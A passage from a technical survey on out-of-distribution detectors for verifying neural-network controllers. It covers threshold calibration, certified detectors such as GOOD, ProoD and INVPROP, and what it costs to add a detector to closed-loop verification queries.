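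Neither benchmark includes a normalizing flow. Seo and colleagues tried two on their simulated car, using 1,000 recordings in which the car never entered the forbidden area. They built a safety filter on each detector and measured the share of unsafe states it recognised. The filter recognised 87% with a flow over states and actions, 56% with a flow over states alone, and 95% with an ensemble that separates disagreement between its members from ordinary noise. These figures include errors in learning the filter. The detectors also worked on several hundred variables computed from camera images, and a flow over the car's three physical variables might do better.

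### What changes with the size of the plant

The kernel density detector did better than the Mahalanobis distance on the lander and the two-link pendulum, which have eight and six state variables, but worse in the four larger environments. On the humanoid it scored 0.666, compared with 0.959 for the Mahalanobis distance. Density estimates become unreliable as the number of variables grows, so results from large robots can mislead an engineer who wants to verify a small plant.

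Of the four detectors that suit a query, ensemble disagreement scored highest in both small environments, with 0.829 and 0.823. Across all six environments it scored almost the same as the autoencoder, but its networks had about 37,500 parameters, compared with 3,900 for the autoencoder. The computation a solver needs depends on the number of neurons and not directly on the number of parameters, but a gap this large suggests that encoding the autoencoder would require much less computation.

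In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues also applied the Mahalanobis distance to states and actions together, which raised the average score from 0.827 to 0.862. The score rose from 0.645 to 0.871 on the two-link pendulum but fell from 0.753 to 0.683 on the lander. They also smoothed the new score over time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the action alone. In their own detector, which models transitions, adding the action raised the average by only 0.010. They attribute this small gain to controllers whose action follows almost entirely from the state.

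The action probably matters more when a verifier checks a new controller against a plant model trained on recordings of an old controller, as in the example of the hard turn at motorway speed. Both benchmarks fit and test each detector on the same controller, so they provide little evidence about this case.

Their own detector had the best average, 0.958. It compares a model of forward transitions with one of backward transitions, but the forward model alone did about as well. Averaging the score over 20 steps helped more, adding 0.040 at medium severity, about as much as the detector's lead over PEDM. In a proof, this averaging is a drawback because one very unfamiliar step can pass if the other 19 are ordinary, and one wrong prediction is enough to invalidate the rest of the modelled trajectory.

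### Why a proof needs more than a good average

ROC-AUC averages over random pairs of inputs and all possible thresholds, whereas a proof uses one threshold and relies on every input the detector accepts.

PEDM's results show how much the threshold matters. It had the best ROC-AUC on the lander, but after a fault it took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to reject anything, and it never rejected anything when only the main engine's effect changed. The developers had set its threshold to the highest score among held-out normal transitions, which accepts nearly every transition. In the follow-up, where the threshold rejected 5% of normal steps, PEDM reacted after 12.5 steps on average, although the faults and environments also differed.

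Even with a well-chosen threshold, an excellent average can hide a large error. Suppose the plant has eight variables and a tester draws anomalies evenly from a box. The detector ranks them all correctly except in one pocket, where its score is lower than on any normal input. If the pocket spans a quarter of the box along each variable, it fills

$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^8=\frac{1}{65{,}536}$$

of the volume, and the ROC-AUC is 0.99998. The lander benchmark scores $20\times334=6{,}680$ steps after each fault. That many random points would miss the pocket entirely about 90% of the time. Yet the pocket is not small in physical terms, since it could cover a quarter of all speeds combined with a quarter of all headings and a quarter of the range of every other variable.

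A single modelled trajectory through the pocket can make a proof false. The pocket's share of the volume is also a poor guide to how often the plant visits it. If the controller steers towards a setpoint inside the pocket, every trajectory ends there. Random testing may find such a pocket, but only a proven bound on the score over whole regions can rule it out.

### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose a threshold with a guarantee, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the data or the quality of the detector. The engineer trains the detector, takes $N$ familiar inputs that played no part in the training, and sorts their scores. For a false-rejection rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold $\tau$ is the $k$-th smallest score, with

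$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil .$$

With 999 calibration inputs and $\alpha=1\%$, this gives $k=0.99\times1{,}000=990$. A fresh input from the same source brings the total to 1,000. If the order of these inputs carries no information, the fresh score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector rejects the fresh input only if its score exceeds the 990th smallest calibration score, which means it ranks from 991 to 1,000. The probability of this is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower the rate.

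The 1% false-rejection rate is an average over possible calibration sets. For independent inputs with continuous scores, the true rate of one calibrated detector follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters 10 and 990. The rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. Small calibration sets leave far more uncertainty. For a robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues calibrated on 30 recordings with a target of 10%. By the same formula, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

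Calibrating a detector to limit false rejections does not limit false acceptances. If a detector gave every input a random score between 0 and 1, calibration would set its threshold near 0.99. It would then reject 1% of familiar inputs, as intended, but accept 99% of unfamiliar ones. Real detectors in the follow-up benchmark had the same problem. After calibration, nearly all of them rejected about 5% of normal steps, but to catch 95% of the steps after a fault, they would have had to reject between 13% and 83% of normal steps.

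Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim a guaranteed rate of detecting unfamiliar transitions, although they calibrate only on data from the training environment. They set the threshold so that only a share $\delta$ of familiar reconstruction errors falls below it, and accept a transition if at least one of the five networks has an error below the threshold. This limits false acceptance only if unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as familiar ones, which is in doubt. Even then, the bound on the false acceptance rate for five networks is $5\delta$, not $\delta$. With $\delta=5\%$, the rule also rejects at least three quarters of familiar transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms.

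### One fresh draw and a whole trajectory

The guarantee from calibrating on 999 separate inputs covers only one fresh input. The engineer can cover every step of a trajectory by calibrating on whole trajectories instead. The engineer takes the highest score from each of 999 held-out trajectories and again sets the threshold at the 990th smallest. A fresh trajectory of the same length from the same source then has at least a 99% probability of being accepted at every step.

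This raises the threshold, because the highest of 50 scores is usually well above a typical one. Seo and colleagues found that the stricter requirement let too many unfamiliar transitions through, so in the car experiment they ignored the highest 5% of scores in each trajectory. That is reasonable for a filter that can intervene briefly and hand back control. In a verification query, however, the proof would not cover a 50-step trajectory with two rejected steps, even though the calibration would count it as a success.

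Seo and colleagues also measured how sensitive the result is to the threshold. With the calibrated threshold, their filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and let the car proceed in 93% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, the share of safe states in which the car could proceed fell to 85%. Calibration gave a good compromise here, but they could confirm this only because they knew the car's true dynamics.

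Calibration on trajectories still assumes that future trajectories come from the same source as the recorded ones, and a new controller breaks this assumption. Suppose a human driver brakes hard in 1% of the recorded trajectories, and the detector gives those trajectories the highest scores. The calibrated detector may reject all of them and still meet its 1% target. If the new controller brakes hard once on every trajectory, the detector then rejects every trajectory, even though the recordings contain hard braking.

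Recalibrating on trajectories of the new controller would restore the guarantee on false rejection, but the engineer would have to run the unverified controller on the plant, and do so again after each retraining. Recalibration can also make the detector accept states missing from the plant model's training data, because it raises the threshold if the new controller reaches such states. The engineer therefore has to retrain the plant model and the detector on some of the new recordings and keep the rest for calibration.

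## Detectors with proven bounds

Calibrating a detector limits how often it rejects familiar inputs, but limiting what it accepts requires a proof over whole regions of inputs. A certified detector has a proven bound on its score that holds for every input in some set. Most work on certified detectors concerns image classifiers, where these sets are small balls around individual images. Verifying a closed loop requires a bound over every state and action that a solver could choose.

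### Capping a classifier's confidence around foreign images

An image classifier with $K$ classes converts its outputs $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into probabilities $p_k=e^{f_k}/\sum_l e^{f_l}$. The largest probability is its confidence, and low confidence can be a sign that an image belongs to none of the classes. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows that small changes to an image can make this sign fail. Its example is a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, that was also trained to have low confidence on images outside those classes. The classifier had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, but changing each pixel by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it overconfident.

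Their own method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), proves that no change of this size raises the confidence for the chimpanzee above 22.7%. The lowest possible value with ten classes is 10%. The proof uses interval bounds, a simple form of bound propagation. If the inputs of a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

$$\sigma(W_+l+W_-u+b)\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma(W_+u+W_-l+b),$$

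where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $W_+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W_-$ only the negative ones. At the last layer this gives an upper bound $D_{kl}$ on each difference $f_k-f_l$ over the whole ball, and the confidence is at most $\max_k 1/\sum_l e^{-D_{kl}}$.

Interval bounds are loose on most networks, so GOOD trains the network to make them tight. To the usual classification loss on familiar images it adds, for each foreign training image, the term

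$$\kappa\,\log\Bigl(1+\tfrac12\bigl(\max_{k,l}D_{kl}\bigr)^2\Bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the guarantee. The logarithm keeps training stable at the start, when the bounds can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. The foreign training images come from a collection of 80 million small photographs, and the tests use other datasets.

Bitterwolf and colleagues report a guaranteed AUC, which is the ROC-AUC computed as if every foreign image had the highest confidence that the bound allows within the ball around it. The table shows results for the version that enforces the bound on all foreign training images.

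| Familiar images | Change per pixel | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, GOOD | Foreign images | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | clothing | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | letters | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| House numbers | 0.03 | 95.5% | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.542 |

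For digits and letters, the strongest attacks lowered the AUC only to 0.538, so the true worst case lies somewhere between 0.033 and 0.538.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.843, 14 points higher than training with the guarantee. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that some of the foreign training images showed the familiar classes, so training the detector to be less confident on them also made it less confident on familiar images. When they enforced the bound only on the easiest 80% of foreign images, the AUC rose to 0.856, but the guaranteed AUC fell to 0.423. A plant detector would face the same trade-off if the engineer sampled artificial "unfamiliar" states that overlapped with the recordings.

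### A separate network for the guarantee

GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 matches that of an ordinary network of the same shallow design, but deeper networks reach 95%, and interval bounds become too loose on them. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, therefore leave the classifier alone and add a small second network, the discriminator $g$. Its output $q(x)=1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$ estimates the probability that $x$ is familiar. Their combined model, ProoD, computes

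$$p(y\mid x)=q(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(y\mid x)+\bigl(1-q(x)\bigr)\tfrac1K .$$

If the bounds show that $q$ is at most 0.1 throughout a ball, then with ten classes the confidence there is at most $0.1+0.9\cdot0.1=0.19$ for any classifier output.

The discriminator's training minimises

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{familiar }x}\log\bigl(1+e^{-g(x)}\bigr)+\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{foreign }z}\log\bigl(1+e^{\bar g(z)}\bigr),$$

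where $\bar g(z)$ is the upper interval bound of $g$ over the ball around $z$. A plant model has no classes, so GOOD's confidence does not carry over to it, but this discriminator does. The engineer would need only recorded state-action pairs and a supply of foreign ones.

ProoD classifies CIFAR-10 with 94.99% accuracy, against 95.01% for an ordinary network. Its guaranteed AUC is 0.461 against CIFAR-100 and 0.533 against house numbers, while its discriminator alone has guaranteed AUCs of 0.571 and 0.656. Strong attacks lowered ProoD's AUC to within 0.014 of the guarantee on all the main test sets, so better verification could hardly improve the guarantees. A guaranteed AUC near 0.5 is still modest. Ranking images by average brightness might give a similar guarantee, since changing each pixel by at most 0.01 shifts the average by at most 0.01.

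The results are much worse at a fixed threshold, which Meinke and colleagues set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. ProoD's bounds then prove rejection throughout the ball for 0.1% of the CIFAR-100 images and none of the house numbers. The discriminator alone does better, at 12.5% and 15.1% respectively, and it reaches 36% for photographs of cars when the familiar images are high-resolution pictures of animals. Even the discriminator therefore gives no guarantee for most foreign images at the threshold a query would need.

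ProoD has another guarantee, which concerns inputs far from all data and suits a plant detector better. The last layer of the discriminator has only negative weights, so

$$g(x)=b-\sum_j w_j\,h_j(x),\qquad w_j>0,\quad h_j(x)\ge0,$$

where the $h_j$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer. Far enough along any ray from the origin, every $h_j$ is linear, and none can fall forever because none can be negative. If at least one of them grows, $g$ falls without limit and the discriminator eventually rejects. The exception is a ray along which no $h_j$ changes. Meinke and colleagues searched for such rays by gradient descent and found none in 100 attempts.

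This constraint on the weights does not increase query size, and it counters the unbounded acceptance regions that autoencoders can have. The detector needs more than one hidden layer, because with only one, $\sum_j w_jh_j$ is convex, so the acceptance region is also convex and covers any gap in the data.

### Random networks, random noise and statistical guarantees

Some detectors, such as those that use dropout, have random outputs. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) verifies properties of networks with this kind of randomness and of networks whose inputs contain random noise. A typical property is that the expected confidence stays below a limit for every noise distribution in a given class.

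The method drops the requirement that each layer's values follow from those of the previous layer, and instead penalises any mismatch using a function of the layer's values. The verifier can then maximise over each layer separately, and the sum of the maxima is a valid upper bound for every choice of penalty functions. An optimiser searches for the functions that make this bound smallest. Linear functions reproduce a standard verification method, while an exponential term lets the bound account for the noise distribution.

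Berrada and colleagues applied this to networks not trained for verification. For the largest, a dropout network with 11.8 million neurons, the guaranteed AUC of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 0 to 0.295. The allowed change was only 0.001 per pixel, a tenth of that in the GOOD experiments. In a test with random noise of at most 0.04 per pixel, the guaranteed AUC rose from 0.054 to 0.232. The noise test is closer to the conditions in control, because sensor errors are usually random rather than chosen by an attacker. But a bound on the expected confidence still allows some noisy readings to receive high confidence.

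Other guarantees are statistical and do not cover a region of inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves limits on the false-rejection rate of a detector that keeps updating itself from incoming data. A stress test moved every unfamiliar input part of the way towards its nearest familiar neighbour. The guarantees held at every distance tested, and the average false-rejection rate never exceeded 5.8%. But the detector caught only 21.6% of unfamiliar inputs when they moved a quarter of the way and 4.1% when they moved halfway, down from 61.5% when they were not moved. A solver that searches for inputs the detector accepts has a similar effect.

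### From small balls to the whole acceptance region

GOOD and ProoD certify neighborhoods of collected images. For a plant with six variables, each scaled from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.01 in the maximum norm fills $0.02^6$ of the volume of the state box. A million such balls cover at most 0.0064% of the box, and a solver may return a counterexample, or miss one, anywhere in the rest.

Meinke and colleagues mention a stricter measure, the worst case over all out-of-distribution samples, but set it aside as uninteresting because a single high-confidence sample brings it close to zero. A proof about a closed loop, however, needs a measure this strict.

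The engineer can ask for it in a query about the detector alone. Let $z_1,\dots,z_N$ be the state-action pairs on which the plant model was trained, $r$ a distance, and $\mathcal D$ a box that contains every pair the loop could reach. The query asks whether a pair $z$ exists with

$$z\in\mathcal D,\qquad s(z)\le\tau,\qquad \lVert z-z_i\rVert_\infty\ge r\quad(i=1,\dots,N).$$

If the solver finds a solution, it is a false acceptance, and the engineer can add it to the foreign training examples and retrain the detector. If the solver returns UNSAT, every accepted pair in $\mathcal D$ lies within $r$ of a recorded one. This bounds the plant model's error only if neither the model nor the plant changes abruptly within that distance.

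The query contains no controller and no time steps, so its result still holds after any retraining of the controller and applies at every step of the loop. The engineer has to repeat the query only after changing the detector, the threshold or the plant model's training data, or if the loop can leave $\mathcal D$.

The detector enters the query as in the earlier sections, and the distances cause the difficulty. A pair is at least $r$ away from $z_i$ if at least one coordinate differs by $r$ or more, upwards or downwards. A mixed-integer solver needs a binary variable for each of these options:

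$$z_j-z_{ij}\ge r-M(1-b^+_{ij}),\qquad z_{ij}-z_j\ge r-M(1-b^-_{ij}),\qquad \sum_j\bigl(b^+_{ij}+b^-_{ij}\bigr)\ge1 .$$

The constant $M$ is large enough that an inequality imposes no restriction when its binary variable is 0. With eight inputs and 10,000 recorded pairs, the encoding has 160,000 binary variables, far more than a small detector has neurons. The engineer may leave out near-duplicate recordings. This removes constraints, so an UNSAT result becomes harder to obtain but remains valid.

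A detector that accepts a pair whenever it lies within $r$ of a recorded one would pass this query by definition. But the loop query would then need a binary variable for each of 10,000 boxes at every step, or 500,000 over 50 steps. A learned detector replaces the recordings with a compressed approximation, so only the one-time query has to include the recordings themselves.

### Counting cells and recordings

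Bound propagation can answer the query without these binary variables. The engineer scales each variable to run from 0 to 1 and divides it into 40 cells of width 0.025. A cell that contains a recorded pair needs no check, because every point in it lies within 0.025 of that pair. For each empty cell, the verifier computes a lower bound on the detector's score. If all these bounds exceed $\tau$, every accepted pair lies within 0.025 of a recorded pair.

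Two variables give $40^2=1{,}600$ cells, and six give $40^6$, about 4.1 billion. The table assumes that one cell takes a millisecond.

| Variables | Cells | Time for all cells | Cells on the boundary of a region ten cells wide | Smallest possible $r$ with 10,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 1.6 seconds | 36 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 47 days | 737,856 | 0.108 |
| 8 | 6.6 trillion | 208 years | 83 million | 0.158 |

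Branch and bound can avoid most of this work. Far from the data, one bound may show that the detector rejects a box containing millions of cells. The verifier then has to split down to small cells mainly at the boundary of the acceptance region. For a cubic region ten cells wide in six dimensions, $10^6-8^6$ cells lie on the boundary, which would take about 12 minutes. This estimate is optimistic because bounds over large boxes are loose, so the verifier will often split boxes that the detector rejects entirely.

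Faster hardware cannot remove the limit in the last column. Each recorded pair covers a cube of side $2r$, so $N$ pairs can cover the whole unit box only if $N(2r)^n\ge1$. With six variables and 10,000 recordings, $r$ is at least 0.108, even if the recordings are perfectly spaced. If the detector accepts the whole box, some accepted pair is at least about 11% of a variable's range away from every recording. A smaller $r$ can be proven only if the detector accepts a smaller region. Real recordings often lie close to a surface of lower dimension. A detector that accepts only pairs near this surface can pass with a small $r$, but it may reject a new controller's actions.

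### Enclosing the region a network accepts

A different approach is to compute the shape of the acceptance region and compare it with the data afterwards. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, enclose the set of all inputs for which a network's output meets given linear constraints. This set is the preimage of those outputs. For a direction $c$, they look for

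$$\min_x\; c^\top x\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad x\in\mathcal X,\quad Hf(x)+d\le0,$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the input domain and $Hf(x)+d\le0$ could state that the detector accepts $x$. All accepted inputs lie on one side of the plane where $c^\top x$ equals the minimum. Planes for several directions together enclose the region. A lower bound on the minimum also gives a valid plane, only farther out.

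Ordinary bound propagation does badly here because it uses only the constraint on the input, and $\mathcal X$ is the entire domain. Kotha and colleagues' algorithm, INVPROP, also uses the constraint on the output. It relies on the fact that for any $\gamma\ge0$,

$$\min_{x\in\mathcal X}\; c^\top x+\gamma^\top\bigl(Hf(x)+d\bigr)$$

is a lower bound, since the added term is at most zero for every accepted input. The algorithm searches for the $\gamma$ that gives the best bound. It tightens the bounds on the hidden neurons in the same way and repeats the process, because a tighter bound in one layer can improve the bounds in all the others. In one control example, these repetitions reduced the volume of the enclosure by four orders of magnitude.

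In their out-of-distribution example, Kotha and colleagues used a classifier with two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 neurons. It has one output for each of two classes and a third for unfamiliar inputs, which it learned from artificial out-of-distribution data. The classifier accepts an input if the larger class output exceeds the third output. They enclosed the accepted region with 40 planes in evenly spaced directions.

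| Method | Enclosure, relative to the accepted region | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP on four quadrants separately | 1.14 | 12 s |

Mixed-integer programming finds the exact minimum for each direction, so most of its excess comes from enclosing a non-convex accepted region in an intersection of half-planes, which is always convex. Treating the quadrants separately gives a union of four pieces that can be non-convex. This union fits better than the single convex piece from mixed-integer programming and takes less than a hundredth of the time to compute. The enclosure is proven, but the ratios are estimated from a million samples.

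To answer the one-time query, the engineer would still have to check that every piece lies within $r$ of the recordings. This check is geometric and no longer involves the network, but it needs the same distance constraints. The excess volume can make the check fail even when the detector itself is fine. The engineer can leave out a gap in the data, such as the one between hover and cruise, only by splitting the domain inside that gap.

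Systems with more dimensions require a coarser shape. For a quadrotor with six state variables, Kotha and colleagues used a box in only the three position variables to enclose the states that lead to a collision. This took 214 seconds. They expect boxes to work best in high dimensions and warn that their way of splitting the domain may not scale. INVPROP is now part of α,β-CROWN, so an engineer who verifies the closed loop with that toolbox can also apply INVPROP to the detector.

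### A score that measures distance

Certifying a detector takes less computation if its score cannot change quickly with the input. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) train a network $f$ to approximate the signed distance to the boundary of the region that the data occupy. This distance is positive inside the region and negative outside. The detector accepts an input if $f(x)\ge0$.

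Their network is 1-Lipschitz, so $\lvert f(x)-f(x')\rvert\le\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$ for all inputs. If $f(x)=-m$ for some $m>0$, every point $x'$ closer than $m$ to $x$ has $f(x')<0$. One evaluation of the network therefore proves that the detector rejects the whole ball of radius $m$ around $x$. For example, if a drone's recordings cover speeds from 0 to 1 and from 4 to 5, the exact signed distance at speed 2.5 is −1.5, which proves that the detector rejects every speed between 1 and 4. If the trained network outputs −1.2 instead, the proof covers only speeds between 1.3 and 3.7, and the verifier needs more evaluations near 1 and 4.

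The bound follows from how each layer is built. The layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances, and then sorts the resulting values within small groups, which never increases distances. Sorting is piecewise affine, so the detector can also be encoded in a mixed-integer or SMT query. Sorting a pair $(a,b)$ takes one ReLU, because the larger value is $b+\max(a-b,0)$ and the smaller is $a-\max(a-b,0)$.

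To count cells, the verifier evaluates $f$ at the centre of each cell of width $w$. The corners are farthest from the centre, at a distance of $\tfrac12w\sqrt n$, so the detector rejects the entire cell if $f$ at the centre is below $-\tfrac12w\sqrt n$. With $w=0.025$, this requires a margin of 0.018 for two variables and 0.031 for six. A conventional network has a larger and usually unknown Lipschitz constant $L$, and a margin of $m$ proves rejection only within a distance of $m/L$. On five artificial datasets with two variables, Béthune and colleagues found lower bounds on $L$ ranging from 27 to 1,421 for a trained conventional network.

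Training needs foreign examples, which the method generates itself. It samples points from a box around the data and moves them towards the current boundary of the network. With the label $y=1$ for data and $y=-1$ for generated points, it then minimises the average of

$$\lambda\max\bigl(0,\,m-y f(x)\bigr)-y f(x),$$

where $m$ is now a small margin fixed in advance and $\lambda$ is a weight. The second term pushes the scores of data and generated points apart as far as the Lipschitz limit allows, and the first penalises points on the wrong side. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best 1-Lipschitz function for this loss equals the signed distance plus $m$, both on the data and on the generated points. The theorem assumes that the generated points fill the rest of the box without overlapping the data, and that training finds the optimum.

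For a trained network, only the Lipschitz bound is certain. This bound alone doesn't guarantee that the detector rejects anything, since the constant function $f(x)=1$ is also 1-Lipschitz and accepts every input. The engineer still has to run the one-time query, but each cell needs only one evaluation. The variables need sensible scaling because the Euclidean distance combines speeds and angles.

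The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On 19 tabular datasets, the method's average rank among 15 methods was 7.1, close to the one-class SVM at 7.5 and behind the isolation forest at 4.5. On one dataset with nine variables, it scored a ROC-AUC of 0.991, almost level with the forest's 0.996. But training can be unreliable even with few variables. On a dataset with only three, the method averaged 0.675 with a standard deviation of 0.37 across runs, while the forest scored 0.9996.

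On handwritten digits, the average ROC-AUC was 0.955 without perturbations, with a guaranteed value of 0.784 when every image could move by a Euclidean distance of 0.14. The guaranteed value ranged from 0.503 for the digit 8 to 0.992 for the digit 1. On photographs of cats and dogs, the ROC-AUC barely exceeded 0.55 even without perturbations. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to the Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between images. It is more meaningful for plant states, but they did not test the method on control data.

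The Lipschitz bound also implies that if $f(x)=m$ with $m>0$, the detector accepts every point within $m$ of $x$. When a verifier has enclosed all reachable state-action pairs at some step in a ball of radius $\rho$, it can prove that the detector accepts them all by evaluating $f$ once, at the centre, and checking that the result is at least $\rho$.

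## What a detector at every step adds to a multi-step query

A certified detector's bounds apply to one set of state-action pairs, but a conditional safety proof requires the detector to accept the state-action pair at every step of the loop. Unless the detector has a simple score bound, the engineer has to encode the detector's network in the query once for each step.

### One query in numbers

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no published experiment. A plant has two state variables and one action. The controller has 40 ReLU units in two hidden layers, the plant model has 60 in three, and an autoencoder serves as detector with 50 in three. Over ten steps, the query contains

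$$10\cdot(40+60)=1{,}000\quad\text{ReLU units without the detector and}\quad 10\cdot(40+60+50)=1{,}500\quad\text{with it.}$$

The autoencoder's three inputs are the two state variables and the action. Under the maximum norm, the acceptance condition therefore consists of six linear inequalities per step, or 60 in total.

A normalizing flow might have three coupling layers of 20 units. A ReLU one-class network needs no decoder, so suppose it has 25 units and four output features. If both measure distance by the sum of absolute values, the counts are as follows:

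| Detector | ReLU units per step | ReLU units in the query | Acceptance constraints in the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| Autoencoder | 150 | 1,500 | 60 linear inequalities |
| Flow | 160 | 1,600 | 70 linear inequalities, 30 extra variables |
| One-class network | 125 | 1,250 | 90 linear inequalities, 40 extra variables |

With three layers of 100 units, the size in the VeriFlow preprint, the flow would bring the query to 4,000 units.

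These counts apply to a detector used as an assumption. When the detector is a proof obligation, each query needs only one copy of it. A query that looks for a rejected pair at step $t$ contains $t$ copies of the controller and plant model, one more controller to compute the action, and the detector. The largest such query, for $t=9$, has $900+40+50=990$ units, slightly fewer than the safety query. However, a proof obligation takes more queries, because each query covers only one way of exceeding the threshold. Over ten steps, the autoencoder takes 60 queries, the flow 80 and the one-class network 160.

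### Why the count misleads

In the worst case, 500 more ReLU units multiply the number of cases by $2^{500}$. But a verifier that splits the starting set instead of the neurons still has only two dimensions to split with the detector added. The two numbers in the starting state determine the whole trajectory, and therefore whether each ReLU unit is active, including those in the detector.

α,β-CROWN can work this way, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It splits a box along its longest side or the side that affects the bound most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If the work per box is proportional to the number of units, the autoencoder raises it by half. The number of boxes may rise or fall.

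The position of the new units also matters. Each detector copy takes the state and action at its own step as input, but no later part of the loop uses its output. The path from $x_0$ to $x_{10}$ passes through $10\cdot(2+3)=50$ hidden layers. The path to the last detector's output also passes through 50, across nine full steps, one controller and the detector itself. If the detectors were in the chain, between one step and the next, the path to $x_{10}$ would pass through 80. Bounds loosen with depth, so adding 500 units beside the chain loosens them much less than adding 500 units within it.

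The acceptance constraints can also shorten the search. Take the earlier loop $x'=1.5x$ with starts in $[0.7,1]$, a detector that accepts $|x|\le1.1$, and an unsafe set that begins at 2. A solver that works backwards from acceptance at step 1 can derive $x_0\le0.733$ and rule out almost nine tenths of the starting interval. In a larger query, this kind of deduction could fix many ReLU units as active or inactive before the search begins. A query with 1,500 units might then be faster to solve than one with 1,000, but there seem to be no published measurements of this for a detector in a closed loop.

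### Bounds that use a constraint on a later layer

Plain forward bound propagation computes each layer's bounds from those of the layers before it. The detector's score is computed after $x_t$, so this method cannot use a limit on the score to tighten the bounds on $x_t or on the states that follow. This is a problem only when the detector is used as an assumption, since a proof obligation needs just an upper bound on the score.

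α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, so Li and colleagues rewrite a side condition as an implication that must hold throughout a box. "If $A$, then $B$" becomes "not $A$, or $B$". For a detector, the verifier must show that each starting state either leads to a rejected pair at some step or ends in a safe state. It can close a box as soon as one of these alternatives has a proven positive margin over the whole box.

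In the example with $x'=1.5x$, a two-step query holds for a starting state $x_0$ if the detector rejects the state at step 1 ($1.5x_0>1.1$) or the state at step 2 is safe ($2.25x_0<2$). Neither condition holds throughout $[0.7,1]$. Splitting the interval at 0.85 completes the proof, because every $x_0$ in the left half meets the safety condition and every $x_0$ in the right half meets the rejection condition.

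The engineer should record which alternative closed each box. Boxes closed by rejection add nothing to the guarantee, so their share of the starting states is a lower bound on the share that the proof leaves out. Here the bound is one half, but the true share is eight ninths because the detector also rejects some starts in the left half at step 1.

The tool supports operations including exponentials, logarithms and products, so an engineer could directly enter a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel or a normalizing flow with affine coupling. The verifier bounds each nonlinear operation between linear functions, and these bounds are looser on larger boxes.

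Newer methods use the constraint to shrink the box before splitting it. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, exploit the fact that bound propagation produces linear bounds in terms of the input. Applied to a detector, such a bound would say that the score at some step is at least $a^\top x_0+c$ for every start in the box. An accepted trajectory must then satisfy $a^\top x_0+c\le\tau$. For a coordinate $i$ with $a_i>0$, this gives a new upper limit,

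$$x_{0,i}\;\le\;\frac{1}{a_i}\Bigl(\tau-c-\sum_{j\ne i}\min_{x_{0,j}}a_jx_{0,j}\Bigr),$$

where each minimum is over the box. Suppose both coordinates run from 0 to 1, the lower bound on the score is $2x_{0,1}+x_{0,2}$, and the threshold is 1. Then $x_{0,1}$ can be at most 0.5, and the verifier can discard half the box. In the one-dimensional example, this step cuts $[0.7,1]$ to $[0.7,0.733]$, and the safety proof then succeeds without a split.

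Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because the result is again a box. Their complete clipping keeps the slanted boundary and bounds individual neurons over the part of the box that satisfies the constraints. With one constraint, the method only needs the best value of a single multiplier, which a sorting procedure finds exactly. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a commercial linear programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and had similar accuracy.

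The constraints in these experiments come from the property being verified and the verifier's case splits, not from a detector. The closest test to a detector constraint checks the stability of neural controllers inside a level set of a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that must decrease along every trajectory. The level-set condition $V(x)\le\rho$ has the same form as a detector's $s(z)\le\tau$.

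For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN without clipping found no proof within three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping succeeded, after 29 hours. Clipping can thus determine whether a proof with a side condition finishes. The side condition here is a level set, which restricts the current state directly. In the ten-step illustration, the last detector's output comes after 50 hidden layers. Linear bounds over that many layers are looser, so clipping removes less.

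A proof with fewer subproblems can take longer. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping roughly halved the subproblems but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

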